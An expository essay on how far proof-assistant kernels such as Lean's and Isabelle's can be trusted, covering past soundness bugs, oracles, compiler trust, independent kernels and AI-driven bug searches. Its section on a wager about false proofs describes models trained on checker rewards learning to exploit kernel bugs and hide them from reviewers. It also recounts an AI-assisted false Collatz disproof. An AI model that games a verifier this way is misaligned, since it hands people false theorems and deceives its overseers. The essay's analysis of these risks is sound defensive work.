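Verifying a kernel in a different logic protects against more errors. Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalising Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory. This would give a Lean kernel verified outside Lean. It would also let users translate Lean proofs about numbers and sets of numbers into set-theoretic proofs that Isabelle could check one by one. A sceptic could then accept an individual theorem without trusting any Lean kernel. Bresolin and Mamino leave open whether the translation would be practical for long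 proofs.

Isabelle/ZF would still need axioms for the inaccessible cardinals, so changing the host does not remove the assumption that Gödel's theorem requires, though it lets a user choose which system's axioms to rely on. The bugs described above were errors in the code. A proof in the kernel's own system protects against such errors nearly as well as a proof in another system, as long as independent checkers confirm it.

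## What is trusted outside the kernel

A theorem can depend on much more than the kernel that checked it. Users add definitions and axioms, call outside solvers and run compiled code, and any of these can make a false statement provable without changing the kernel's rules of inference. Provers check some of these additions and only record others. The theorem also depends on the compiler that built the kernel and the machine that runs it.

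### Definitions and overloading

Suppose a user adds a constant c with the axiom c = t, where t is an expression that doesn't mention c. We can replace c with t throughout any proof, which turns the axiom into t = t. If the conclusion doesn't mention c, the replacement doesn't change it, so the old theory could already prove it. The definition is therefore a conservative extension.

HOL provers also let users define a new type by selecting the elements of an existing type that meet some condition. The user must first prove that at least one element meets it, because no type in the logic may be empty. Removing such a definition is harder, since each statement about the new type has to become a statement about the selected elements of the old one. *Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2018) proves that both kinds of definition can be eliminated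 from every proof.

Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle for higher-order logic, also allows overloading, in which one constant has separate definitions for different types. For instance, "+" can mean one operation on numbers and another on matrices. Users can then prove a theorem once and apply it to every type whose "+" obeys certain laws, and large libraries rely on this. But overloading makes the condition that t must not mention c too strict, because addition of lists may reasonably refer to addition of their elements, which is the same constant at another type. Instead, replacing constants by their definitions must always come to an end.

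Isabelle2005 hardly checked this. Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, recount how Steven Obua got it to accept two definitions of a property c:

- For a pair consisting of a list and an element, c holds if it holds for the list with that element added at the front.
- For a list, c holds if it fails for the pair consisting of the rest of the list and its first element.

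Under the second definition, c holds for a list with the single element x exactly when c fails for the pair (empty list, x). Under the first, c holds for that pair exactly when it holds for the one-element list, so c holds for that list exactly when it doesn't.

From Isabelle2007 on, the kernel followed references from one constant to another and rejected circles. In 2014 Kunčar and Popescu found that it missed circles that pass through a type:

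1. Declare a truth value c without defining it yet.
2. Define a type T whose elements are "true" and c.
3. Define c as "T has more than one element".

If c is true, T has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle accepted all three steps and could then prove anything.

Kunčar and Popescu's repair tracks references through types as well as constants. They proved that Isabelle/HOL stays consistent if no two definitions of a constant overlap and every chain of references from a definition ends. The developers adopted the repair in Isabelle2016. According to *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, the web page that distributes the patch, the repair had no observable effect on the build time of Isabelle and its large archive of proofs.

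That consistency proof was on paper. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) gives the first machine-checked proof, which follows the same construction with occasional corrections. The new proof still assumes that every chain of references ends. No program can decide this for arbitrary overloading, so Isabelle accepts only restricted forms, for which any endless chain should show up as a detectable cycle.

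Kunčar had published a proof of this too, but Gengelbach and Åman Pohjola (2022), in *A Verified Cyclicity Checker*, found a false lemma in it. The lemma implied that replacing type variables always makes a type larger, unless it only renames them. But replacing α with β in the type α → β gives β → β, which is the same size. They found a different proof, checked it in HOL4, and built a verified program that detects the cycles. Combined with the earlier work, this gave the first verified kernel for higher-order logic with overloaded definitions, 17 years after Isabelle2005. This kernel is separate from Isabelle's own.

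### Lean's axiom report

A prover can check that a definition is harmless but not that an axiom is true, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. An ordinary theorem uses at most three: one makes equivalent propositions equal, another provides a way to choose an element from any non-empty type, and the third concerns types formed by treating related elements as equal. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. For example, Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof by assuming the missing claim, and the gap appears on the list as an axiom.

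The check marks in Lean's editor cover only the proof on the screen. According to the Lean manual, a theorem still gets its check marks when it relies on an unfinished lemma elsewhere.

The axiom report comes from a program outside the kernel, and that program has had bugs. According to Lean's release notes, it once failed to follow references from one axiom to another, so it could omit the axiom that recorded trust in the compiler. A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, and such a program can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. Users can detect this by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel.

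The manual recommends a tool called comparator for proofs from potentially malicious sources, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The user writes the statement to be proved in a separate file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep hostile code away from the rest of the machine. It then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. The user must still trust comparator, the sandbox and the wording of the statement.

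### Oracle tags and trust tags

HOL provers can also accept theorems from outside programs, which they call oracles. In HOL4, a function takes any statement and the name of an oracle and returns the statement as a theorem, without a proof. The theorem carries the oracle's name as a tag, and so does every theorem derived from it. In the example from HOL's *mk_oracle_thm*, the oracle SimonSays supplies the theorem that every proposition is true. A user derives "false" from this theorem, and the result also carries the tag SimonSays. Combining that result with a theorem from a second oracle, Serena, gives a theorem with both tags.

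A theorem without such a tag does not depend on any oracle. The tags identify the tools that could have caused a contradiction, but they don't prevent one.

Isabelle's oracles work similarly. Isabelle also records a skipped proof as the work of an oracle, and since 2019 it has had a function that lists every oracle used anywhere in a theorem's history. According to Isabelle's manual, it is up to users to judge whether an outside tool is reliable enough, and errors also arise in the connection to the tool, including the translation between two logics.

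ACL2, the prover on which Davis modeled Milawa, records trusted extensions by file. Some of its features, such as running operating-system commands or replacing a function with raw Lisp code, can make the system unsound. An author who wants to use them must first declare a trust tag. ACL2's *Defttag* describes the tag as a contract in which the author guarantees that the extension is correct, in whatever sense the author defines. ACL2 prints a note for each tag and lists the tag in the file's certificate and in the certificates of all files that include that file.

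According to ACL2's *Custom-certify-book-commands*, ACL2 by default does not certify files that use trust tags, skip proofs or add axioms. Users can lift this restriction, but the certificate records that they did. Someone who receives files from a stranger should recertify them all and read the code for every exception the certificates record.

Some of these records take readers more work to check than others. A Lean axiom is a precise statement that a mathematician can try to prove or refute. An HOL4 tag gives only the name of a tool, and a trust tag points to code that could do almost anything.

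### Solvers with and without certificates

SAT solvers, which test whether a propositional formula can be true, are a common choice of oracle. If the solver finds an assignment of true and false to the variables that makes the formula true, anyone can check it. If it reports that no such assignment exists, we must either trust it or ask for a certificate.

A certificate is a list of small inferences that ends in a contradiction. Suppose the formula requires all four of these:

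- p or q
- p or not q
- not p or q
- not p or not q

The first two give p, because one of them would fail if p were false. The last two give "not p" in the same way. The certificate lists these two conclusions and then the contradiction between them. Real certificates can have millions of steps, but each step is as simple as this.

A program that checks such lists is much simpler than a solver, so people can prove it correct. The theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate for a formula, the formula has no solution. The solver can then have bugs, because the checker will reject any certificate for a formula that does have a solution. The earlier proof that 1,000 is even used the same reflection method.

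Lean's tactic bv_decide, which proves statements about the fixed-size integers that processors use, relies on certificates from a solver. In a discussion thread that Breitner started about the tactic (*Heads up*, 2026), Kim Morrison explained that users need not trust the solver but do trust the tactic's code for checking certificates. Lean runs this checker as compiled code for speed, so the checker's correctness theorem applies only if the compiled code does what the theorem describes. If the kernel evaluated the checker instead, users would have nothing new to trust.

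*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a chip project that had to rely on a solver whose results the kernel did not check. AI agents designed the chip, and Lean's kernel checked the step from the specification to some of the circuit designs. But only SAT-based tools checked whether later versions of the circuit, including the one for manufacture, matched the earlier ones. Lean had no general way to read Verilog, the language that describes the circuit, so its kernel could not check those steps.

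A certificate would have only partly solved this. It would have shown that a particular formula has no solution, but Hickey would still have had to trust the program that turned two circuits into that formula. Cryptography has a similar gap. *SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger et al., 2026) reviews attempts to verify systems that produce cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. It finds that these attempts leave key components unverified and depend on trusted tools to translate the system into the prover's language.

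### Compiled evaluation in Lean

The tactic native_decide applies compiled code to any claim that a program can decide:

1. Lean compiles the decision program and runs it.
2. If the result is "true", Lean adds an axiom stating that the program returns "true" on this input.
3. From this axiom and a theorem that the program is correct, the kernel derives the claim.

The kernel could also evaluate the program, but often too slowly to be practical. Besides the compiler and the runtime, users of native_decide must trust certain library annotations that tell the compiler to replace a function with faster code, often written in C. For some of these annotations, Lean requires no proof that the two versions agree. If they disagree on any input, a user can prove a contradiction by evaluating the function on that input once in the kernel and once as compiled code.

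Until early 2026, theorems of this kind depended on a single general axiom about the compiler. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, objected that the axiom covered "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", since anyone could add more annotations. The axiom was therefore useful only for confirming that a theorem didn't use it.

Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each computation, and version 4.35 removed the old mechanism. A sceptical reader can see from the new axioms exactly which results to recompute by other means, but the axioms don't make the compiled code more reliable. Mathlib avoids the issue by banning native_decide.

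In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits described such a disagreement in a function that extracts part of a string. For some inputs, the compiled code returned a different string from the one that the function's definition in the logic gives. This yielded a contradiction, from which the company derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor showed check marks for the proof.

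The company found the fault while using an AI model to review code. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The developers fixed the memory problem behind it within about three hours and the remaining disagreement within five days. The kernel had worked correctly, and the axiom report for the false proof listed the extra axiom, so anyone who read the report would have been warned.

### A runtime fault under a verified program

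Proofs about software depend on the runtime even when they don't use `native_decide`. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* is about lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for faults in which an AI agent ran the program about 105 million times on generated inputs. The agent did not know that the code was verified. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere:

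- The part of Lean's runtime that reserves memory for arrays could reserve too little, after which a program could write beyond the end of the array. This affected every version of Lean 4 released by April 2026.
- The code that reads archive files could make the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved any theorems about this code.

The theorem about compression remains true because it describes functions in Lean's logic, where memory overruns cannot occur. The fault can make the running program behave differently from those functions. Lean4Lean and con-leche depend on the same runtime, so their correctness theorems would not rule out such a fault either.

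The result still speaks well for verification. The search was extensive, and it found faults only where the proofs did not apply.

### Thompson's compiler argument

A compiler can also introduce a fault deliberately. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how someone could hide a change in a compiler so that nobody could find it by reading source code:

1. Alter the compiler's source so that it inserts a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
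2. Alter it further so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it inserts both alterations.
3. Compile this source, install the result, and restore the original source.

The installed compiler now adds the alterations to every later version of itself, although the source code of the compiler and the login program shows no sign of them. If the target were a proof checker instead of the login program, the altered checker could accept a chosen false theorem. A proof that the checker's source code is correct would not help, because the machine code would no longer correspond to the source.

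In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) use Thompson's argument to criticize machine-checked mathematics. They argue that believing a Lean proof requires trusting the kernel, the C++ compiler that built it and the operating system, and that formal checking has therefore only hidden the chain of trust.

Trusting the kernel's verdict also means trusting the layers beneath it, including the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. It doesn't require trusting the AI model that wrote the proof, because the kernel checks every step regardless of where the proof came from. To reduce the reliance on any one compiler or operating system, the same proof can be checked by a kernel built with another compiler and run on another operating system. A hidden alteration would then go unnoticed only if it were present in every combination.

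### Diverse double-compiling

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) turned the idea of using a second compiler into a test for Thompson's attack. The test requires a compiler's source code S, its executable A, which supposedly came from compiling S with an earlier copy of A, and an unrelated compiler T.

1. Compile S with T. The resulting program, B, consists of different machine code from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as S prescribes.
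2. Compile S again, this time with B, to get a program C.
3. Compare C with A, byte by byte.

If A contains no hidden alteration, A and B are two versions of the same compiler, so they produce identical output from identical input. Compiling S with A gives A, so compiling S with B must also give A, and the comparison succeeds. If A contains a hidden alteration that T doesn't insert, B and C will lack it, and C will differ from A.

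Wheeler supported the method with a formal proof and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler that had been corrupted on purpose. T may be slow and may have bugs, provided that it compiles S correctly and does not insert the same alteration. The test also assumes that:

- S is the complete source, and we know how A was built from it.
- Compiling the same source twice gives the same bytes, with no dates or random choices in the output.
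- The machine and the program that compares the files are honest.

A match shows only that A corresponds to S. An error or malicious instruction in S will pass the test, so someone still has to read S or prove it correct. Users must also trust the hardware and have reason to believe that nobody tampered with both compilers.

### CakeML's compiler

The verified compiler for CakeML, the version of ML used to build Candle, is itself a program, and compiling it with an ordinary ML compiler would have brought back Thompson's problem. Its developers instead had it compile itself inside HOL4:

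1. They defined the compiler as a function in HOL4's logic and proved it correct.
2. The translation tool mentioned earlier turned the function into a provably equivalent CakeML program.
3. HOL4 applied the function to that program, deriving every step of the computation by inference. The result was a theorem that compiling the program gives a certain sequence of bytes.
4. By the correctness theorem from step 1, those bytes are machine code that behaves like the program, and so like the original function, unless it runs out of memory.

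The theorem is about the machine code itself, and no other compiler helped to produce that code. If the theorem is true, the code can't contain a hidden alteration of the kind Thompson described. Gengelbach and Åman Pohjola also compiled their cycle detector to machine code with CakeML.

HOL4 runs on an ordinary ML system, though, so a hostile compiler could in principle have altered HOL4 to accept a false theorem about CakeML. It would have to do this consistently throughout a very long proof, which seems far-fetched. Users must also trust the mathematical model of the processor, the operating system, and a small amount of code for loading the program and for input and output.

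In 2019 a group that included several of CakeML's developers extended the proof to a processor they had designed and verified themselves, so they no longer had to trust a model of someone else's processor. They still had to trust the physical hardware and the tools that turn a circuit description into it. The kernel-checked part of Hickey's chain ends at the same point.

### Metamath Zero

The CakeML theorem depends on HOL4, a large system. Carneiro's Metamath Zero project aims for a checker small enough to serve as the starting point for trust in other provers. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) describes a plan to use the checker to verify itself, down to its executable file.

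Metamath Zero puts axioms, definitions and theorem statements in a short specification file for people to read, and proofs in a separate binary file designed for fast checking. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026), about software for teaching logic, reports that checking Metamath's whole library of set theory takes under 200 milliseconds. It also notes that a user can introduce a new logic by declaring its symbols and axioms in the specification, without changing any trusted code. The new axioms must still be right, but they are in the file that people are supposed to read.

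*Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) provides the model needed for the verification, covering the effects of x86 instructions and enough of Linux for simple input and output. A theorem about the checker can then refer to the actual bytes of its executable file: whenever this file runs on a specification and a proof and reports success, the stated theorems follow from the stated axioms.

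The logic for this work is equivalent to Peano arithmetic. This is strong enough, and Gödel's theorem is not an obstacle, because the correctness theorem concerns only what the checker accepts. The paper provides the model and the specification but not the finished correctness proof.

Even a finished proof would be circular if only Metamath Zero's own checker had accepted it. Metamath Zero is small enough that other people can avoid this problem by writing their own checkers for the same format. The developers of the teaching software Carnap have already written one in the language Zig. If several checkers accept the proof, a fault in any one of them matters less.

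Below that, users would still depend on the specification file meaning what they think it means, on Linux loading the program and passing data correctly, and on the processor behaving like its model. Davis and Myreen's theorem about Jitawa also assumes that the processor matches its model. Further proofs about software can't establish this for a particular chip. That requires testing the chip or repeating the check on a different one.

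## Many independent checkers, and the AI search for kernel bugs

Most kernels have no correctness proof, and where one exists, some other program had to check it. Users who want more assurance can require several separately written kernels to accept the same proof. If the programmers made different mistakes, a false theorem that one kernel accepts should be rejected by another. This is a good defence against accidents but a weaker one against someone who searches for bugs on purpose, and in 2026 AI models became good at that search.

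### One exported file, several kernels

We can compare kernels only if they read the same input. Lean's source files are unsuitable because they may contain programs that run while Lean processes them. An export tool therefore writes out the definitions, theorems and proofs as plain data. In the discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), one participant reports that the export of a one-line proof about addition is 572 lines long, because it also includes everything the proof depends on.

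Each kernel reads the file and checks it with its own code, and the user accepts the theorem only if every kernel accepts it. Adding a kernel under this rule needs no justification. The new kernel can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, so at worst it blocks valid proofs.

A kernel that replaces another needs justification. Without a correctness proof, the evidence is its record on proofs already known to be valid or invalid. The invalid ones are essential, because a program that accepted every proof would get all the valid ones right.

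### Comparator

Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, builds each submission in a sandbox and takes out only the exported file for checking. Users can have an outside kernel check this file in addition to the official kernel's check.

Comparator protects the kernel from hostile programs by having it check an exported file. A program that runs in the same process as the kernel has many ways to get a bad proof accepted, but the exported file contains no programs, so a bad proof in it can pass only if the kernel itself checks something wrongly. Comparator therefore stops attacks on any kernel bug that can be exploited only by a hostile program running alongside the kernel. It can't stop attacks that need only the exported file, but additional kernels might catch those.

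Lean also uses Comparator to judge entries on its leaderboard for AI systems that formalise mathematics. If a bug gets through Comparator, an AI system could receive credit for a theorem it had not proved.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner launched the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 to test kernels on exported files. It had five kernels by late February, seven in March and 36 entries in late November. By then it was running each entry on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no agreed answer. An entry may decline a test without penalty, and a crash or timeout counts as declining. The ranking depends first on how many invalid proofs an entry accepts.

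In the November snapshot, 11 entries were correct on all 247 tests that have a right answer, and 27 accepted no invalid proof. The table lists some of the entries and the processor time each needed to check Mathlib.

| Entry | Language | Invalid proofs accepted (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 150 | 63 seconds |
| official kernel | C++ | 0 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
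| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 148 | 16.0 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 144 | 17.0 minutes |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 0 | 143 | 40.3 minutes |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 2 | 116 | timed out |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 148 | 96 seconds |

Checking a proof again with one of the fastest kernels adds little time, since nano-lean needs about a thirtieth of the official kernel's time. But a fast kernel that handles large libraries can still be unsound. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "rpylean"*, rpylean accepts all of Mathlib and rejects no valid test, but it also accepts four invalid proofs.

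AI has also made kernels easier to write. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel that an AI agent wrote entirely in Vow, a new programming language, using Anthropic's Claude Code. The description calls the kernel "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the kernel accepted two invalid proofs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a modified version of the established kernel nanoda, with all the changes written by Claude. It passed every test. Nanobruijn may have done better because an AI system that modifies a mature kernel inherits years of corrections.

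Even a perfect score shows only that a kernel avoids the mistakes somebody thought to test for, and some of the tests exist only because a kernel had already made the mistake.

### When kernels disagree

Lean4Lean, the Lean kernel that Carneiro is proving correct, accepted no invalid proofs but rejected seven valid ones. One of the seven is a test that, judging by its name, comes from OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a collection of Lean proofs about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations for fluid flow. The proofs show, among other things, that for some smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force, the Navier–Stokes equations have no smooth solution that lasts for all time.

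Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted this test, including con-leche, which has a machine-checked consistency proof. Eight declined it or timed out, and only Lean4Lean rejected it, so the fault is almost certainly in Lean4Lean. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* gives no cause, but its figures for some other tests offer a clue. Lean4Lean wrongly rejected five performance tests. Three of these runs stopped after about 0.78 seconds, using about 245 MB of memory, and so did the runs on three invalid proofs of a similar kind. This suggests that Lean4Lean reached a fixed limit, perhaps its cap on nested calls, before judging any of the six proofs. If so, it rejected the three invalid proofs without establishing that they were invalid.

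The Navier–Stokes run lasted 76 seconds and may have failed for a different reason. Lean4Lean also checks that Lean's basic definitions exactly match the expected ones, so it is sensitive to the version of Lean. In February, Breitner suspected a version mismatch when Lean4Lean had trouble with newly updated tests.

A wrong rejection can't make anyone believe a false theorem. But users who require every kernel to accept a proof must either investigate each rejection or stop using the kernel that produced it. If they get used to dismissing Lean4Lean's rejections, they may dismiss a correct one.

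Some disagreements between kernels have no right answer, because Lean has no complete written specification. In January the Arena showed that nanoda accepted theorems whose statements were not propositions. Breitner conceded that nobody could prove anything false this way. But there was "not much more to rely on for a specification than the official kernel", so Breitner thought it best for other kernels to match it. Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, added the missing check.

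When developers match their kernels to the official one, they remove harmless differences, so the remaining disagreements are more likely to reveal real bugs. But some of the agreement then comes from copying. If the official kernel handles a corner case incorrectly, kernels that copy its behaviour will have the same bug.

### The search for bugs in 2026

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False, a proposition from which everything follows. It found seven in Rocq, three in unofficial Lean kernels and none in Lean's official kernel. The unofficial kernels were easier to break than the one they were supposed to check. They could still help, since both the official kernel and the unofficial one would have to accept a false proof.

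In June, slides from Lean (2026) argued for having several kernels: "Disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". The slides named the official kernel, nanoda, Lean4Lean and nanobruijn. These four are less independent than the slides imply, because Lean4Lean derives directly from the official kernel's code and nanobruijn from nanoda's, leaving only two separate code bases.

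The official kernel had a clean record until 22 July 2026, when Lean's release notes announced a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program in the kernel's own process, so Comparator users were safe.

#### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Nobody had proved it. Kumar, who had helped to build the verified prover Candle, produced the disproof with AI assistance and used it to publicise a company that works with Candle.

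The disproof was invalid, but as Paulson recounts, both Lean and nanoda had accepted it. De Moura's postmortem traces this to two unrelated errors:

- The official kernel had a missing check in its code for nested inductive types.
- Nanoda had a missing check in its code for projections, which extract one component from a structure.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda error, and it was fixed about a week before anyone reported the Lean one, so the disproof passed nanoda only in an outdated version. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the Lean bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour. This time Comparator gave no protection by itself, because the official kernel still accepted the exported proof. Lean4Lean had the same error.

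It is unclear how the AI model came to use both errors. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available.

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. Lean's notice of 28 July 2026 also included a promise to invest in testing and in more independent kernels. Updating would have stopped this proof, but his argument depends on the second kernel having no other bug that a searcher could use, and nobody knew whether it had one.

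#### After July

Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixed a possible soundness bug. The other six corrected lesser faults or added precautions. Two of the five soundness bugs affected Comparator users who did not also run an outside kernel such as nanoda. One was the bug behind the Collatz disproof, and the other was a newly reported bug in the handling of universe levels.

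This release still contained a soundness bug, present since at least version 4.28.0, in the cache that records which expressions the kernel has found equal. However, kernels that rebuild the relevant data themselves reject the bad proof, as Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains. The fault that Trail of Bits reported in September, also after work with an AI model, was outside the kernel.

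Most of these discoveries probably came from better searching, since a kernel doesn't acquire so many bugs in one summer. Stérin's failure to break the official kernel in March was therefore weak evidence that it was sound. A failed search shows that any bugs are hard for that searcher to find, and a stronger model may find them a few months later.

### Why the error rates do not multiply

If two kernels each wrongly accept one invalid proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept the same invalid proof only once in a million. With three kernels, the rate falls to one in a billion. Agreement would then be almost as good as a correctness proof, but independence is doubtful even when nobody is searching for bugs.

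In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this assumption. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, and all the versions were then run on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable. Yet at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, far more often than if the failures had been independent. Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

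The Arena's November results show a similar pattern. Nine entries wrongly accepted 29 invalid proofs in total. Five of the 97 tests, all about nested inductive types, account for 16 of these errors, whereas an even spread would put only one or two in any five tests. Six entries, written in five programming languages, failed the same one of these five tests. Some of the six are variants of one another, so perhaps four separate projects made the same mistake. The official kernel's failure in July also involved nested types.

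AI-written kernels might make this worse. If the same model writes several kernels, it could misunderstand the same rule each time, whatever language it uses. The Arena's results are not detailed enough to confirm this, but separate kernels from one model are weaker evidence of independence than kernels from different people.

The two errors behind the Collatz disproof were unrelated, though, so correlation can't explain why the false proof passed both kernels. The one-in-a-million figure applies to an invalid proof chosen at random, but someone searching for a false proof needs only one that triggers a bug in each kernel, however rare such proofs are.

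The searcher can also attack the kernels one at a time. If it takes a week to find a bug in each of two kernels, finding both takes two weeks, plus the work of combining them in one proof. Adding a kernel therefore adds to the effort of an attack instead of multiplying it. A third kernel may still be worth adding, since the searcher would then need a third bug that is compatible with the other two. Some bugs can't be combined because a proof that triggers one will fail an unrelated check in the other kernel. Lean's notice of 28 July says that the bug in nested types was, by its nature, one that could be combined with others.

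A single sound kernel in the group stops every false proof, even if all the others have bugs. A verified kernel such as con-leche is therefore a better addition than another unverified one. Its consistency proof rules out the kind of bug a searcher would look for, if the proof's assumptions hold and the compiled program behaves as the proof describes.

Extra kernels don't protect against errors in the parts they share. If the export tool writes out the wrong theorem, or the user misstates the theorem, every kernel may correctly accept a proof of a statement the user didn't intend.

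### A wager on false proofs

In September 2026 two people who work with formal methods bet $256, payable to charity, on whether a false AI-generated Lean proof would fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass Comparator and claim a significant result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it, and the flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. Both people expect more soundness bugs, so the bet is about whether anyone will notice them.

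The person betting that it will happen has a background in security. AI companies have strong incentives to reward models in training for Lean proofs that pass a checker, and this kind of training has repeatedly produced models that cheat. If exploiting a kernel bug earns a model the same reward as a real proof, training may teach it to exploit such bugs, and perhaps to hide them from any reviewer who would withhold the reward. This may already have begun, since OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and the security specialist says it is unclear whether the company searched for all of them deliberately or found some because a model had cheated.

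The person betting against it, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, thinks exploits are brittle. For example, writing out the faulty declaration in the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean source produces an error before the declaration reaches the kernel. Experts can safely load an exported proof and examine it with many tools, and a deception would have to get past all of them. Code that interferes with Lean also tends to use distinctive commands that a text search can find. This side's main worry is that an AI system can bury a short exploit in millions of lines, where it is much harder to find than in a short proof.

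The Collatz episode gives both of them some support. The bug report came three days after the disproof was published, but reviewers who examined the disproof could tell that it was a cheat. People were also suspicious because it claimed to disprove a famous conjecture. But in November AI produced a genuine Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the one that people checked with con-leche, so an astonishing claim is no longer much reason for suspicion.

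The bet is therefore closer than the history of kernel bugs alone would suggest, especially because a misstated theorem counts. Experts have to catch such a mistake by reading the statement and its definitions, and tools for finding kernel exploits may not help. If nobody produces a qualifying proof by the deadline, that will be only weak evidence that experts catch false proofs. The terms require someone to discover the flaw, so the person who bet against a qualifying proof would also win if a false proof existed but nobody had caught it by then.

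## Agents that must approve their own successors

When a verifier makes a mistake, someone may believe a false theorem. The mistake can do more damage if a program acts on the verdict, especially if it can build another program that also acts on verdicts. Researchers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have used such programs as a simplified model of an AI system that rewrites itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the wider difficulty that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, so the agent never has to reason about itself.

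### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In a simple version of their model, the agent has a theory T, and its goal is that nothing harmful ever happens. Let Safe(b) be the statement that nothing harmful ever happens if the agent takes action b. The agent takes b only if it finds a proof of Safe(b) in T, and otherwise it shuts down.

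Each agent acts once, and its action may include building a successor that follows the same rule with a theory U. A program that keeps running counts as a series of agents, each building the next.

The builder usually can't list the successor's actions, since the successor may be useful precisely because it finds actions the builder has not thought of. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, take the "Vingean principle" from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff: a builder must be able to trust a successor by reasoning about its general properties, without predicting what it will do. The builder therefore argues:

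1. The successor takes an action c only if U proves Safe(c).
2. If U proves Safe(c), then Safe(c).
3. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The builder can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 2 is a reflection principle for U, limited to statements about safety. If U is the same theory as T, then by Löb's theorem T proves line 2 for an action c only if it already proves Safe(c). A builder that could prove line 2 for every action could prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. It prevents the builder from approving an exact copy of itself, or even its own continued operation.

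Milawa avoided this problem because it only had to show that each new checker accepted no statement that wasn't already provable. Its users then inferred that the provable statements were true. An agent that must prove its actions safe has to make that inference itself.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) suggests forbidding the second agent to act, so that it serves only as a theorem-proving assistant. The first agent can then check each proof before acting on it. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. This is safe, but the part of the program that decides what to do never improves.

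### A chain of three agents

The builder can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA). Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "for every action c, if T₀ proves Safe(c), then Safe(c)", and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom with T₁ in place of T₀. Agents A₀, A₁ and A₂ use T₀, T₁ and T₂ respectively.

1. A₂ considers building A₁, which will act only on T₁-proofs of safety. T₂ has an axiom stating that such proofs are right, so A₂ builds A₁.
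2. A₁ considers building A₀. T₁ has the corresponding axiom about T₀, so A₁ builds A₀. A₂ did not have to consider this step separately, because building A₀ is just another action that T₁ proves safe.
3. A₀ can take ordinary actions that PA proves safe, but it cannot approve another agent that uses PA. It could still build one with a weaker theory, such as primitive recursive arithmetic.

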